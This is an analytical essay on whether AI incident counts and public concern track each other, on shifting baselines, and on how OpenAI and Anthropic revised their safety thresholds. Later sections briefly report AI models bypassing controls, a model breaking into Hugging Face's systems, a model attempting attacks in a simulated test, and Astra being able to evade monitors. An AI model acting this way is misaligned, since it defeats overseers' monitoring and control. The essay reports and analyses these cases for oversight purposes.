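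The evidence on the rate of invented citations is indirect. American cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025. For the rate to stay the same, lawyers would have had to use AI in about 15 times as many filings, which seems unlikely. Better detection probably accounts for much of the rise, because Charlotin only began collecting cases in April 2025. The decline in 2026 is more encouraging. Worldwide decisions fell by 19 percent between the first and third quarters, and if AI use grew by 10 percent over the same period, errors per use fell by about 26 percent. Cases added later or a shift to less visible errors could erase much of that improvement.

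Charlotin concludes that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered", but the total can't show whether he is right. Courts could find out by checking every citation in a random sample of filings, including those no opponent had challenged. Software could do some of the checking. In Liu's tests, GPT-5 with access to legal databases and the web caught all the nonexistent cases and 84 percent of the misrepresented ones. It caught only 18 percent of wrong page references, because free databases often leave out official page numbers.

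## Whether public concern about AI fades or grows as incidents accumulate

About half of American adults are more concerned than excited about AI. That share jumped between 2022 and 2023 and has neither fallen nor risen much since, although recorded AI incidents have kept increasing. Worries about jobs seem to explain recent changes in concern better than the number of incidents does.

### Background noise or a running total

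Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, quotes Daniel Atherton, an editor of the AI Incident Database, who warned against letting present harms become "part of the background noise". If that happens, each new incident will get less attention than the last, and concern about AI will stay level or fall while the failures continue. If people instead treat incidents as accumulating evidence, concern should rise with the total, even when no single incident stands out.

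The second way of judging matters most for gradual harms. Simon Mylius, a researcher who works with the database, told Booth that privacy violations and disinformation are hard to notice in any one case but add up to significant harm. Someone who judges such cases one at a time will miss most of that harm.

Both predictions could be true, since attention to each incident could fall while overall concern rises. Testing them requires a count of incidents, a measure of the attention each one gets, and surveys that repeat the same question, but only the survey data are good.

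### Counts that depend on the news

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, up 55 percent, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The annual count stayed below 100 until 2022. Members of the public submit news reports to the database, and editors check them and merge reports of the same event. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents from news sites in several languages. It records many more incidents, with a monthly peak of 435 in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326 per month.

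Both sources rely on the press, so a kind of failure that stops being news drops out of the count. The number on record is the product of two things:

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share that reach the news and the database

If actual incidents triple while each becomes half as likely to get coverage, the record grows by only 50 percent. If journalists lose interest faster than failures multiply, the record shrinks, and AI appears to be getting safer. A falling count could therefore mean that incidents have become the background noise Atherton fears. The record can also overstate growth in incidents. Atherton told Booth that part of the rise reflects closer media scrutiny of AI.

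Incident counts also depend on what editors choose to research. The database added 101 entries from August to October 2025, judging by the numbering in Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*. It added 108 in the next three months, Atherton reported in February 2026, and 148 from May to July 2026. But at least 15 of those 148 came from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that reports of fake election videos there had prompted a search through older local news. He warns that such clusters partly reflect what he was researching, so they don't measure how often harms occur.

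A count of events also hides differences in scale, because one entry can stand for a small mishap or for thousands of victims. One new entry concerns a name-reading system that skipped and misannounced graduates at an Arizona college. After an update in December 2025, the chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualized images of people per hour, by one estimate that Booth cites.

The OECD's automated *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* appears to count some incidents more than once. In early October 2026, it had separate entries on consecutive days for what seems to be the same fake video of the Indian actress Janhvi Kapoor, and three overlapping entries about attacks on South Korean financial firms. Its list of about 18,100 items also includes hazards, such as a warning about superintelligent AI from the head of SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor.

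*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the database with a record that doesn't depend on journalists. California requires companies testing autonomous vehicles to report every collision within ten days. From 2019 to early 2025, the monthly number of autonomous-vehicle incidents in the database was almost unrelated to the number of reported collisions, with a correlation of 0.12 (1 would be a perfect match). The researchers also used each source separately to assign every month to a stage, such as "rapid expansion". The two sources gave the same stage in 15 percent of months, compared with about 10 percent expected by chance.

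The comparison uses a small part of the database, with at most four autonomous-vehicle incidents in a month and often none. Totals for all kinds of AI over several years may be more informative. Even so, Abraham and colleagues expect incident reports without context to persuade people that "AI is becoming more hazardous rather than more common". The database draws on press coverage and can also contribute to it. Early in 2026, a post on the database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian ran a headline attributing a similar finding to a "study".

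One source that doesn't rely on reporters suggests that AI incidents are rising. In surveys of business leaders that Stanford HAI ran with the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organizations reporting an AI incident was 8 percent in both 2024 and 2025, but among those organizations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 percent. The surveys leave out China and depend on what companies notice and admit.

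### Is each incident getting less coverage?

A rough calculation from the database suggests that coverage per incident has fallen steeply. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) puts the database at 4,743 reports about 962 incidents in March 2025, or 4.9 reports per incident. By mid-October, Abraham and colleagues counted about 5,300 reports and 1,200 incidents. The database had therefore added roughly 240 incidents and 560 reports, or 2.3 new reports per new incident.

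Richards and colleagues give good reasons to distrust this figure. A handful of people submit most of the reports, and one told the researchers that they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or time ran out. Submitters with more incidents to record would have less time for each, so the ratio would fall even if newspapers covered every incident as heavily as before. The newer incidents also had less time to attract follow-up stories.

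The number of reports also depends on the type of incident. Autonomous-vehicle incidents in Abraham's data averaged 7.5 reports each and deepfake incidents 3.8, so the overall average would fall if deepfakes made up a larger share of incidents, even if interest in both types held steady. Which harms get covered also varies with an outlet's politics. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found, in a sample of 31,252 articles from six countries, that right-leaning American outlets wrote most about malicious uses of AI, and left-leaning ones about its social, economic and environmental effects.

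The OECD states that AI incidents have been getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. This is more consistent with growth in other AI coverage, such as product launches, investments and elections, than with journalists losing interest in incidents. But it doesn't show whether the tenth fake video of a politician gets less coverage than the first, which would require comparing similar incidents over several years.

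### A jump in concern, then a plateau

The longest American series comes from the Pew Research Center, which asks adults whether the growing use of AI in everyday life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The most recent round surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points (Pew Research Center, 2026). The table, based on *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

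| Year | All adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 30–49 | Ages 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 |

Nearly all of the overall rise in public concern came between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT introduced chatbots to the public and before most of the incidents now on record. From mid-2025 to mid-2026, the number of entries in the AI Incident Database grew by about 40 percent, while concern rose by 2 points, which could be due to chance.

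An international survey by the polling company Ipsos shows a similar pattern. It asks people whether they agree that products and services using AI make them nervous. According to Stanford HAI, 39 percent agreed in 2022, 52 percent in 2023, 50 percent in 2024 and 52 percent in 2025. The 2025 round covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April, but the set of countries has changed between rounds. The share who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI rose from 55 to 59 percent between 2024 and 2025, so people can become more hopeful about AI without becoming less nervous.

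The plateau is awkward for both predictions. In the simplest version of the running total, each incident adds a little concern, and some of the existing concern fades:

change in concern = (new incidents × concern added by each) − concern that fades

If concern stays level while new incidents increase by half, each incident must be adding less concern, or more of the old concern must be fading. Either would support the idea that incidents become background noise. But incidents may never have had much influence on how people answer Pew's question. The question also has a limited range of answers, so someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 would give the same answer in 2026, however much more worried they had become.

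Question wording also affects how much concern surveys measure. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent American surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when offered one, as 37 percent did in Pew's survey. Negative views still outnumbered positive ones in all five. However, agreement between surveys at one time is little evidence of a trend, which has to be measured by repeating the same question over time.

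Average concern has held steady, but younger and older adults have moved in opposite directions. Concern among adults under 30 has risen by 13 points since 2023, while concern among those aged 50 to 64 has fallen by 12. It also fell among people over 65, from 61 percent in 2023 to 56 percent in 2025. Most of the change in the 50-to-64 group was towards feeling equally concerned and excited, which is roughly what we would expect if people were getting used to AI. The share who were mainly excited rose only from 7 to 8 percent. Results for a single age group have a wider margin of error than the total, but a decline in three successive years is unlikely to be chance alone.

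### Jobs, electricity bills and warnings from insiders

Old and young people hear about many of the same AI failures, though from different sources, so incidents don't easily explain why concern would rise in one group and fall in the other. Expectations about jobs match the differences better. From 2024 to 2026, the share of adults under 30 who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over 20 years rose from 61 to 73 percent. Among people aged 50 to 64, it rose only from 69 to 72 percent. Comparing a few groups can't establish that fear of unemployment caused the rise in concern, but it supports that explanation better than one based on the number of incidents.

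Workers have also become more worried about their own jobs. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reported in September that 27 percent of U.S. workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up 7 points from a year earlier. The Gallup question is about technology in general, but it is hard to think of a technology other than AI that would explain so large a rise in one year.

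Attention to the dangers of AI surged in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a warning that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. A resignation would not normally count as an AI incident because it harms nobody, but this one apparently drew more public attention than most of the failures recorded that year. Insiders may matter because they keep track of how incidents add up, which other people don't. When David Robinson left OpenAI soon afterwards, he cited cases of AI models bypassing controls, according to the OECD's entry on his warning. People who had missed those cases could learn of them together from someone who had studied them professionally.

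Several polls followed within weeks. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In a YouGov poll from 18 to 21 September, reported in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said people worried much more about humans using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity.

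Demand for action was high by then. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) gives the main result of a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten thought the government should prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. But these polls can't show how much of this demand was new. Pew's latest round of polling was in June, before Coxon resigned, so another round is needed to tell whether the plateau has ended.

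AI also became an issue in the midterm elections that November. The law firm WilmerHale wrote in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. Households see their electricity bills every month, so this grievance can persist without news coverage. It also doesn't depend on AI making mistakes, because a data centre can raise local power prices even when all its systems work perfectly.

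The midterm elections give a sense of how strongly people felt about AI, since a majority can want stricter rules for it and still vote mainly on issues such as the economy. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also reported that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well and that strong legislation had become much more likely.

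### How long growth keeps incidents noticeable

If people judged the number of AI incidents as they judge the weather, incidents should still seem abnormal. At a growth rate of 55 percent a year, the present number is about 5.8 times the number four years earlier:

1.55⁴ ≈ 5.8

The formula for expected weather, with equal weights, gives a similar ratio of 6.3, which holds as long as growth continues at that rate.

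If growth stopped, the ratio would drop to 2.6 after two years, 1.6 after four and 1 after eight, when people would regard the highest number of incidents ever recorded as normal.

Growth in recorded incidents is likely to slow somewhat. Another four years of 55 percent annual growth would mean about 2,100 entries for 2029, and people have to check each one by hand. If the editors can't keep up, the recorded growth will level off for reasons unrelated to AI.

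The ratio of 6 is only an illustration, because the 55 percent figure comes from a single pair of years and the lag comes from tweets about temperature. People may adjust to AI far more quickly than to the weather, since AI news comes daily while a given week in July comes once a year. Someone whose baseline was the OECD monitor's six-month average would have found January 2026 only a third above normal. The calculation also assumes that people are aware of the total number of incidents, but a reader who notices about two AI failures a month will go on noticing two whether the database adds 20 that month or 50.

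### How AI failures differ from warm weeks

An AI failure is a separate event, often with a victim whom a reporter can name, whereas warm weeks differ from one another only in degree. A single AI failure can therefore attract attention however many came before it, as some mass shootings still do. In late 2023, parents in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that students had circulated fake nude images of girls at the local high school. Police never recovered the pictures, according to Richards and colleagues, but parents organized meetings, the council made a statement and newspapers in Britain covered the story.

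Unlike a warm week, a harmful AI product can be blamed on a named company, which gives people a target for their anger and regulators someone to call. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber immediately suspended its autonomous driving. Abraham and colleagues contrast this with deepfakes, which anonymous people make with freely available software. After adjusting for media attention and the spread of the tools, they estimate that deepfake incidents rose to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there for the remaining 43 months of their data. The adjustment is crude because it measures the tools' spread by how many developers bookmarked them on a software-sharing site. If the estimate is roughly right, deepfakes are the AI harm most at risk of being accepted as normal, since the problem has persisted and no single company can end it.

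The public can be angry about an incident without knowing who caused it, however. Richards and colleagues found that identifiable companies did not bring more accountability, and many incidents involving large technology companies drew few or no formal responses. Incidents in which nobody knew who had built or used the system made up 9.4 percent of the database but 29 percent of the incidents with a recorded response. Most of these were deepfakes, and the responses came from victims, parents and legislators. The two studies are compatible because one concerns whether people demand action and the other whether action reduces the harm. Anonymous wrongdoing may provoke stronger demands for action because victims have nobody to sue.

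New kinds of failure could also keep people from getting used to AI incidents. Someone who has read about dozens of lawyers citing invented cases may never have read about a model using fake identities to pressure a software volunteer. If people keep a separate baseline for each kind of failure, attention to old kinds can fade while attention to AI as a whole stays high.

The mix of incidents has changed. Booth reports that before 2023, autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems most often involved. Since then, incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered all three combined. Reports of misinformation and discrimination by AI fell in 2025, while reports of people harmed by conversations with chatbots rose. The incidents were sorted by an AI classifier that researchers have not fully validated, so small shifts may be errors.

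Most incidents are still of familiar kinds. Of the 148 entries from May to July 2026, Atherton classed 27 as scams and impersonation and 25 as political influence operations. Only 11 were in the group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, where the newest kinds of failure are most likely to appear, though several cases from late July were too late to be included. Novelty can keep a few incidents in the news without drawing attention to the many scams that resemble last year's.

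### Does one AI's failure lower trust in others?

People may take one AI system's mistake as evidence about other AI systems. Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung tested this in *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), a series of 13 experiments with 3,724 people. Participants learned that either an algorithm or a person had made a mistake in a public service, such as allocating government benefits incorrectly. They then judged how likely another algorithm or person was to fail. People generalized more from the algorithm's failure than from the human's, because they saw AI systems as more alike than people are.

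In *The AI Double Standard* (2025), Aikaterina Manoli, Janet Pauketat and Jacy Reese Anthis told participants about a human or chatbot assistant that had behaved immorally. In the first experiment, with 720 people, participants thought worse of other assistants of the same kind, and the effect was about as strong for humans as for chatbots. In the second, with 684 people, the assistant had a name. Participants still thought worse of AIs in general after a named AI behaved immorally, but a named person's behaviour no longer lowered their opinion of people in general.

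This kind of generalization would help public concern grow as incidents accumulate. If people hold a chatbot's error against robotaxis, then failures in separate industries add to the same concern, and a company with a good record is blamed for its competitors' mistakes. The inference is sometimes reasonable, because many products run on the same few models and can share a fault, but it is less so when the systems have nothing in common but the label "AI".

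Both sets of experiments measured reactions to a failure that people had just read about, so they can't show whether trust keeps falling as failures accumulate or whether the first few cause nearly all of the decline. The second pattern would fit the surveys, in which concern jumped once and then stayed level. No study seems to have directly tested repeated exposure to different AI failures.

People's own experience with AI may reduce their concern. About a quarter of American adults used a chatbot every day in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), and 38 percent of employed adults used one for tasks at work. These users can weigh a report of an AI error against hundreds of answers that seemed fine. Those answers are fair evidence of how AI handles everyday questions, but they are little evidence of how an AI agent behaves with access to a bank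 account.

Generalization also has limits outside the laboratory. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a review of 251 studies, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) found that attitudes depend heavily on what the AI is for. People tend to be more supportive when AI assists a professional, as in medical diagnosis, and more sceptical when it replaces human judgment or threatens civil liberties. A patient who has read about wrongful arrests based on facial recognition may therefore distrust police cameras but still welcome software that checks their X-ray.

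## Ways to keep a reference point fixed

People can't reliably stop their standards from drifting by trying harder. In the experiments with coloured dots, a warning did not help and a small prize helped only partly. But when Effron told participants to judge by reason, repetition stopped softening their moral judgments. Keeping the standard outside anyone's memory, in a chart, an official average or a written rule, may be more dependable. A well-chosen chart makes gradual change easier to see. Written rules have been less stable. OpenAI and Anthropic both revised their promised responses to dangerous AI capabilities as their models became more powerful.

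### A lake that freezes or doesn't

People in Princeton, New Jersey, used to skate and play hockey on Lake Carnegie in winter. As a student there, Grace Liu learned from older residents and newspaper archives that skating had declined steeply over the past century and that people missed it. *Informing the Boiling Frog* explains how this led Liu's research group to ask whether warming is easier to notice in a yes-or-no record than in a series of temperatures.

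In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), Liu, Jake Snell, Tom Griffiths and Rachit Dubey showed people a chart about a fictional town. Some saw its winter temperatures, and others saw whether its lake had frozen each winter. The researchers matched the strength of the two trends. Across experiments with 799 people, those who saw the lake record thought climate change had affected the town more, by 0.40 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the lake group would give a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group about 61 percent of the time. The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more, although only the other group had seen temperatures. Charts of real lakes and temperatures gave similar results.

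The researchers think people looking at the lake record see a sudden shift. In follow-up experiments, they asked 398 people whether the data contained a noticeable shift and in which year it was largest. People who saw yes-or-no data were more likely to report a shift and agreed more closely on the year.

Steady warming can look abrupt in such a record. Suppose a lake freezes whenever the winter's average temperature is below 0 °C, and winters vary around their long-run average with a standard deviation of 1 °C. If the long-run average is −1 °C, the lake freezes in 84 winters out of 100. At 0 °C it freezes in 50, at 1 °C in 16 and at 2 °C in two.

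The underlying trend is gradual, so the shift that people perceive is an illusion, as the researchers call it. Someone who believes in it may look for a cause in one year, or assume that the change is over. Dubey told Grist that "we are not hoodwinking people" because both charts represent the same amount of warming. That answers the charge of picking convenient data, but not of leaving a false impression. The experiments don't show which group judged better, because there is no correct answer to how much climate change has affected a fictional town. People may also care more about a frozen lake than about a temperature, or find the lake chart easier to read, and the researchers accept that both could have contributed to the difference between the groups.

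A yes-or-no record also stops being informative once the answer is always the same. In the example, warming from 3 °C to 4 °C wouldn't change the record, because the lake would already have stopped freezing. A monthly record of whether any court had found an AI-invented citation would now be yes every month, whether there were ten cases or 500. To be useful, the record has to track something that doesn't yet happen in every period. Even then, the experiments measured only people's impressions of a chart, and the researchers leave the question of whether such charts lead to action to future work.

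### Why weather agencies move their baseline

When forecasters call a day warmer than normal, they usually mean warmer than the *climate normal*, the 30-year average for that place and time of year. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, used to define normals over non-overlapping 30-year periods, the last of which was 1961–1990. In 2015 it decided that countries should update their normals every ten years. The current period is 1991–2020.

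Updating a climate normal can change whether a year counts as warm. In the United States, the normal annual temperature was 11.3 °C for 1971–2000 and is 11.8 °C for 1991–2020. A year averaging 11.6 °C is warmer than the older normal but cooler than the newer one.

Agencies update climate normals because most users want to know what weather to expect. A power company estimating next winter's demand, or a farmer choosing what to plant, would make worse decisions with an average from the 1960s than with a recent one.

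However, the updates can hide long-term change. Suppose the temperature rises 0.05 °C a year and an agency has just calculated a normal from the previous 30 years. The next year will be 15.5 × 0.05, or about 0.78 °C, above normal. By the tenth year, the gap will be 24.5 × 0.05, or about 1.23 °C. The agency then updates the normal, and the following year is only 0.78 °C above it, despite being the hottest so far.

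The WMO's solution was to keep 1961–1990 as a fixed baseline for measuring long-term climate change while updating the normals for everyday use. Forecasts can then use recent conditions without obscuring the long-term change, provided that publications state which baseline they use.

A fixed period doesn't guarantee that people will notice the change. Hyde and Albarracín found in their survey that record-breaking days, which are defined by comparison with all earlier years, made only a small difference to how Americans perceived the heat. People can also disagree about which period to use. The 2015 Paris Agreement set goals for limiting warming above "pre-industrial levels" but didn't define the years. Scientists usually use 1850–1900, when thermometer records first covered much of the world, although people had already been burning coal on a large scale for decades.

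Few people had used a chatbot in 2022, so the number of AI incidents in almost any recent year looks alarming by comparison. A comparison with a fixed year therefore needs a rate rather than a count.

### Written limits on dangerous AI

A rule written in advance can fix a limit before anyone has a reason to move it. NASA's engineers judged how much O-ring damage was acceptable after seeing it, with the next launch already scheduled. Two AI developers have tried to make such decisions in advance. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Both documents describe dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and what the company will do if a model acquires them.

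OpenAI at first said it would not release any model with more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. The original limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the change was smaller than it sounds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, which the company said had played no part in its practical work. The framework stopped covering persuasion, such as the use of AI to manipulate voters. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and would be handled through other policies.

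OpenAI's 2025 framework has two levels. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. For Critical models, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It also allowed itself to lower its requirements if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards, so the standard can move with the behaviour of the least careful competitor. If OpenAI did lower them, it would have to announce the change, judge that overall risk did not meaningfully increase, and remain more protective than the rival.

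Anthropic's early policy changes were small. Its public log (Anthropic, 2026) shows that in 2024 the company finished a round of safety evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. The next version of the policy extended the interval to six months, to avoid rushing the tests and making them worse. In May 2025, Anthropic made what it described as a minor revision to its ASL-3 security standard, which removed the requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it put ASL-3 into effect for a new model, Claude Opus 4.

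Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026. On 10 February, it wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached one of its thresholds for automating AI research. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy. The earlier versions had committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do from stricter measures that it recommends to the whole industry. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* says of those stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

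Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also made some commitments that apply only if it is confident that competitors are doing the same.

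### What happened when models reached the limits

OpenAI reached a Critical threshold first. In February 2026, it had classed GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at the High level for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release broke OpenAI's own commitments. Six months later, OpenAI was testing Astra, a model that could find and exploit unknown security flaws. By then, another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI described its response in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026).

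| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused work on it that did not meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned run on hold, and said it would revise the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release |
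| 3 September | Released Astra |

OpenAI judged Astra by the same two conditions for Critical that it had published in April 2025, and announced that the model met them. Its response is harder to reconcile with the text. A plain reading of "halt further development" would require a complete stop until the new standard was ready, but OpenAI paused some of its work and continued the rest under stricter controls. OpenAI could reply that it was specifying the required controls during those weeks. But OpenAI itself wrote the controls, decided they were sufficient and restarted the training.

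OpenAI had also said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical. On 18 August, when Astra might already have been Critical, it had not yet done so. Most of the document dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The threshold still had effects. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities. It estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored work. One simulated test gave models a very hard task and an enticing opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving it. Astra never did so, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried in 56 percent of runs without its usual safeguards. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors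 when told to. The judgment that the safeguards were sufficient therefore rested partly on Astra not being inclined to evade them.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research works differently. A model can meet it by replacing all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The company can also meet it if it observes or expects AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold:

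normal year: 3 × 3 = 9-fold improvement

year at double speed: 9 × 9 = 81-fold improvement

The second figure is 81 rather than 18 because a year at double speed contains two years of progress, and the gains multiply. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the speed of progress, not doubling researchers' productivity, which might speed up progress by much less.

On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The statements are compatible because the filing concerned the direction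 of the company's research rather than a single model.

For this threshold, Anthropic's plan includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, tests of its models' behaviour, and risk reports that outside experts review. Under the policy, the company may also pause development when it is not required to. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. The pause shows that a company can act cautiously under a flexible policy. But outsiders could not have predicted the pause from the threshold, or held Anthropic to one if it had decided against it.

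### Did the standards move as the models approached them?

Critics say developers loosen their rules when the rules are about to become burdensome. The timing of several changes fits this claim. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before applying it, and gave up its unilateral commitments two weeks after admitting that it was struggling to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

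The timing of a revision is weak evidence, though. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, so a revision would usually fall close to the release of an important model. Developers also learn more about a danger as they get closer to it, which is a good reason to correct a threshold they wrote when the danger was hypothetical. The direction of the changes is more informative, and it is mixed. In 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, and in April 2026 it gave the power to approve outside reviewers to the trust that helps oversee the company.

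The charge is stronger against the promised responses than against the definitions of danger. Both companies announced that they had reached a threshold when they could have argued that they hadn't, and Anthropic did so before any current model had met it. But the commitment to do something specific and burdensome at that point, regardless of competitors, weakened. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on an AI safety forum, was an early criticism of this gap at OpenAI. It called the 2025 version more sensibly structured than the original, but concluded that the new framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it said little about how certain OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

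GovAI, an AI governance research organization, defended part of Anthropic's rewrite. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it argued that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments a company won't follow. It was also concerned that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points can be right. A promise that nobody intends to keep is a poor reference point, but once a company withdraws it, outsiders have less to measure the company's conduct against.

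Anthropic does at least keep its old standards public. It publishes earlier versions of the policy, often with the changes marked, and *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording of goals that the company has completed or significantly altered. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a goal of becoming, by January 2027, at least as good at finding ways around its own safeguards as the outsiders it rewards for doing so. It recorded the goal as met in October. Anthropic made that judgment itself, but anyone can compare the result with the original wording.

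Developers could go further by copying the WMO's solution. They could update a threshold when they learn more and still report how each new model compares with the original threshold. Readers could then tell whether a model was acceptable because it was safe or because the threshold had changed.

### A limit for routine failures

These frameworks were not designed for everyday AI failures. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. AI tools could invent court citations for decades without coming near that limit. A fixed limit for invented citations would need a definition of what counts as one, a maximum rate and a stated consequence for exceeding it.

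The event should be something that two people would classify the same way. "AI misled the court" leaves room for the definition to widen or narrow as cases become rarer or more common. "The filing cites a decision that does not exist" is better because it's easy to check. A court would also have to decide in advance how to classify borderline cases, such as an invented quotation from a real decision.

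The rate should come from a large random sample of filings. Suppose a court sets a limit of one bad filing in 1,000. A sample of 300 would probably contain none even if the true rate were at the limit. A sample of 3,000 would contain three on average, so the court could act if it found more than three. If the true rate were half the limit, this rule would raise a false alarm about 7 percent of the time. If the true rate were twice the limit, the rule would fail to detect the excess about 15 percent of the time.

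The consequence should take effect unless someone can justify stopping it. OpenAI's August rules for its research do this better than NASA's launch hold, which a manager could waive before each flight. When OpenAI's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Similarly, a court could announce that if a sample exceeds the limit, every filer must attach a copy of each decision they cite until two later samples fall below the limit.

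Courts might later have good reasons to change the limit, for instance if checking 3,000 filings proved too expensive or AI tools became much more reliable. A court that raised it to two in 1,000 should keep publishing whether filings meet the original limit of one in 1,000.
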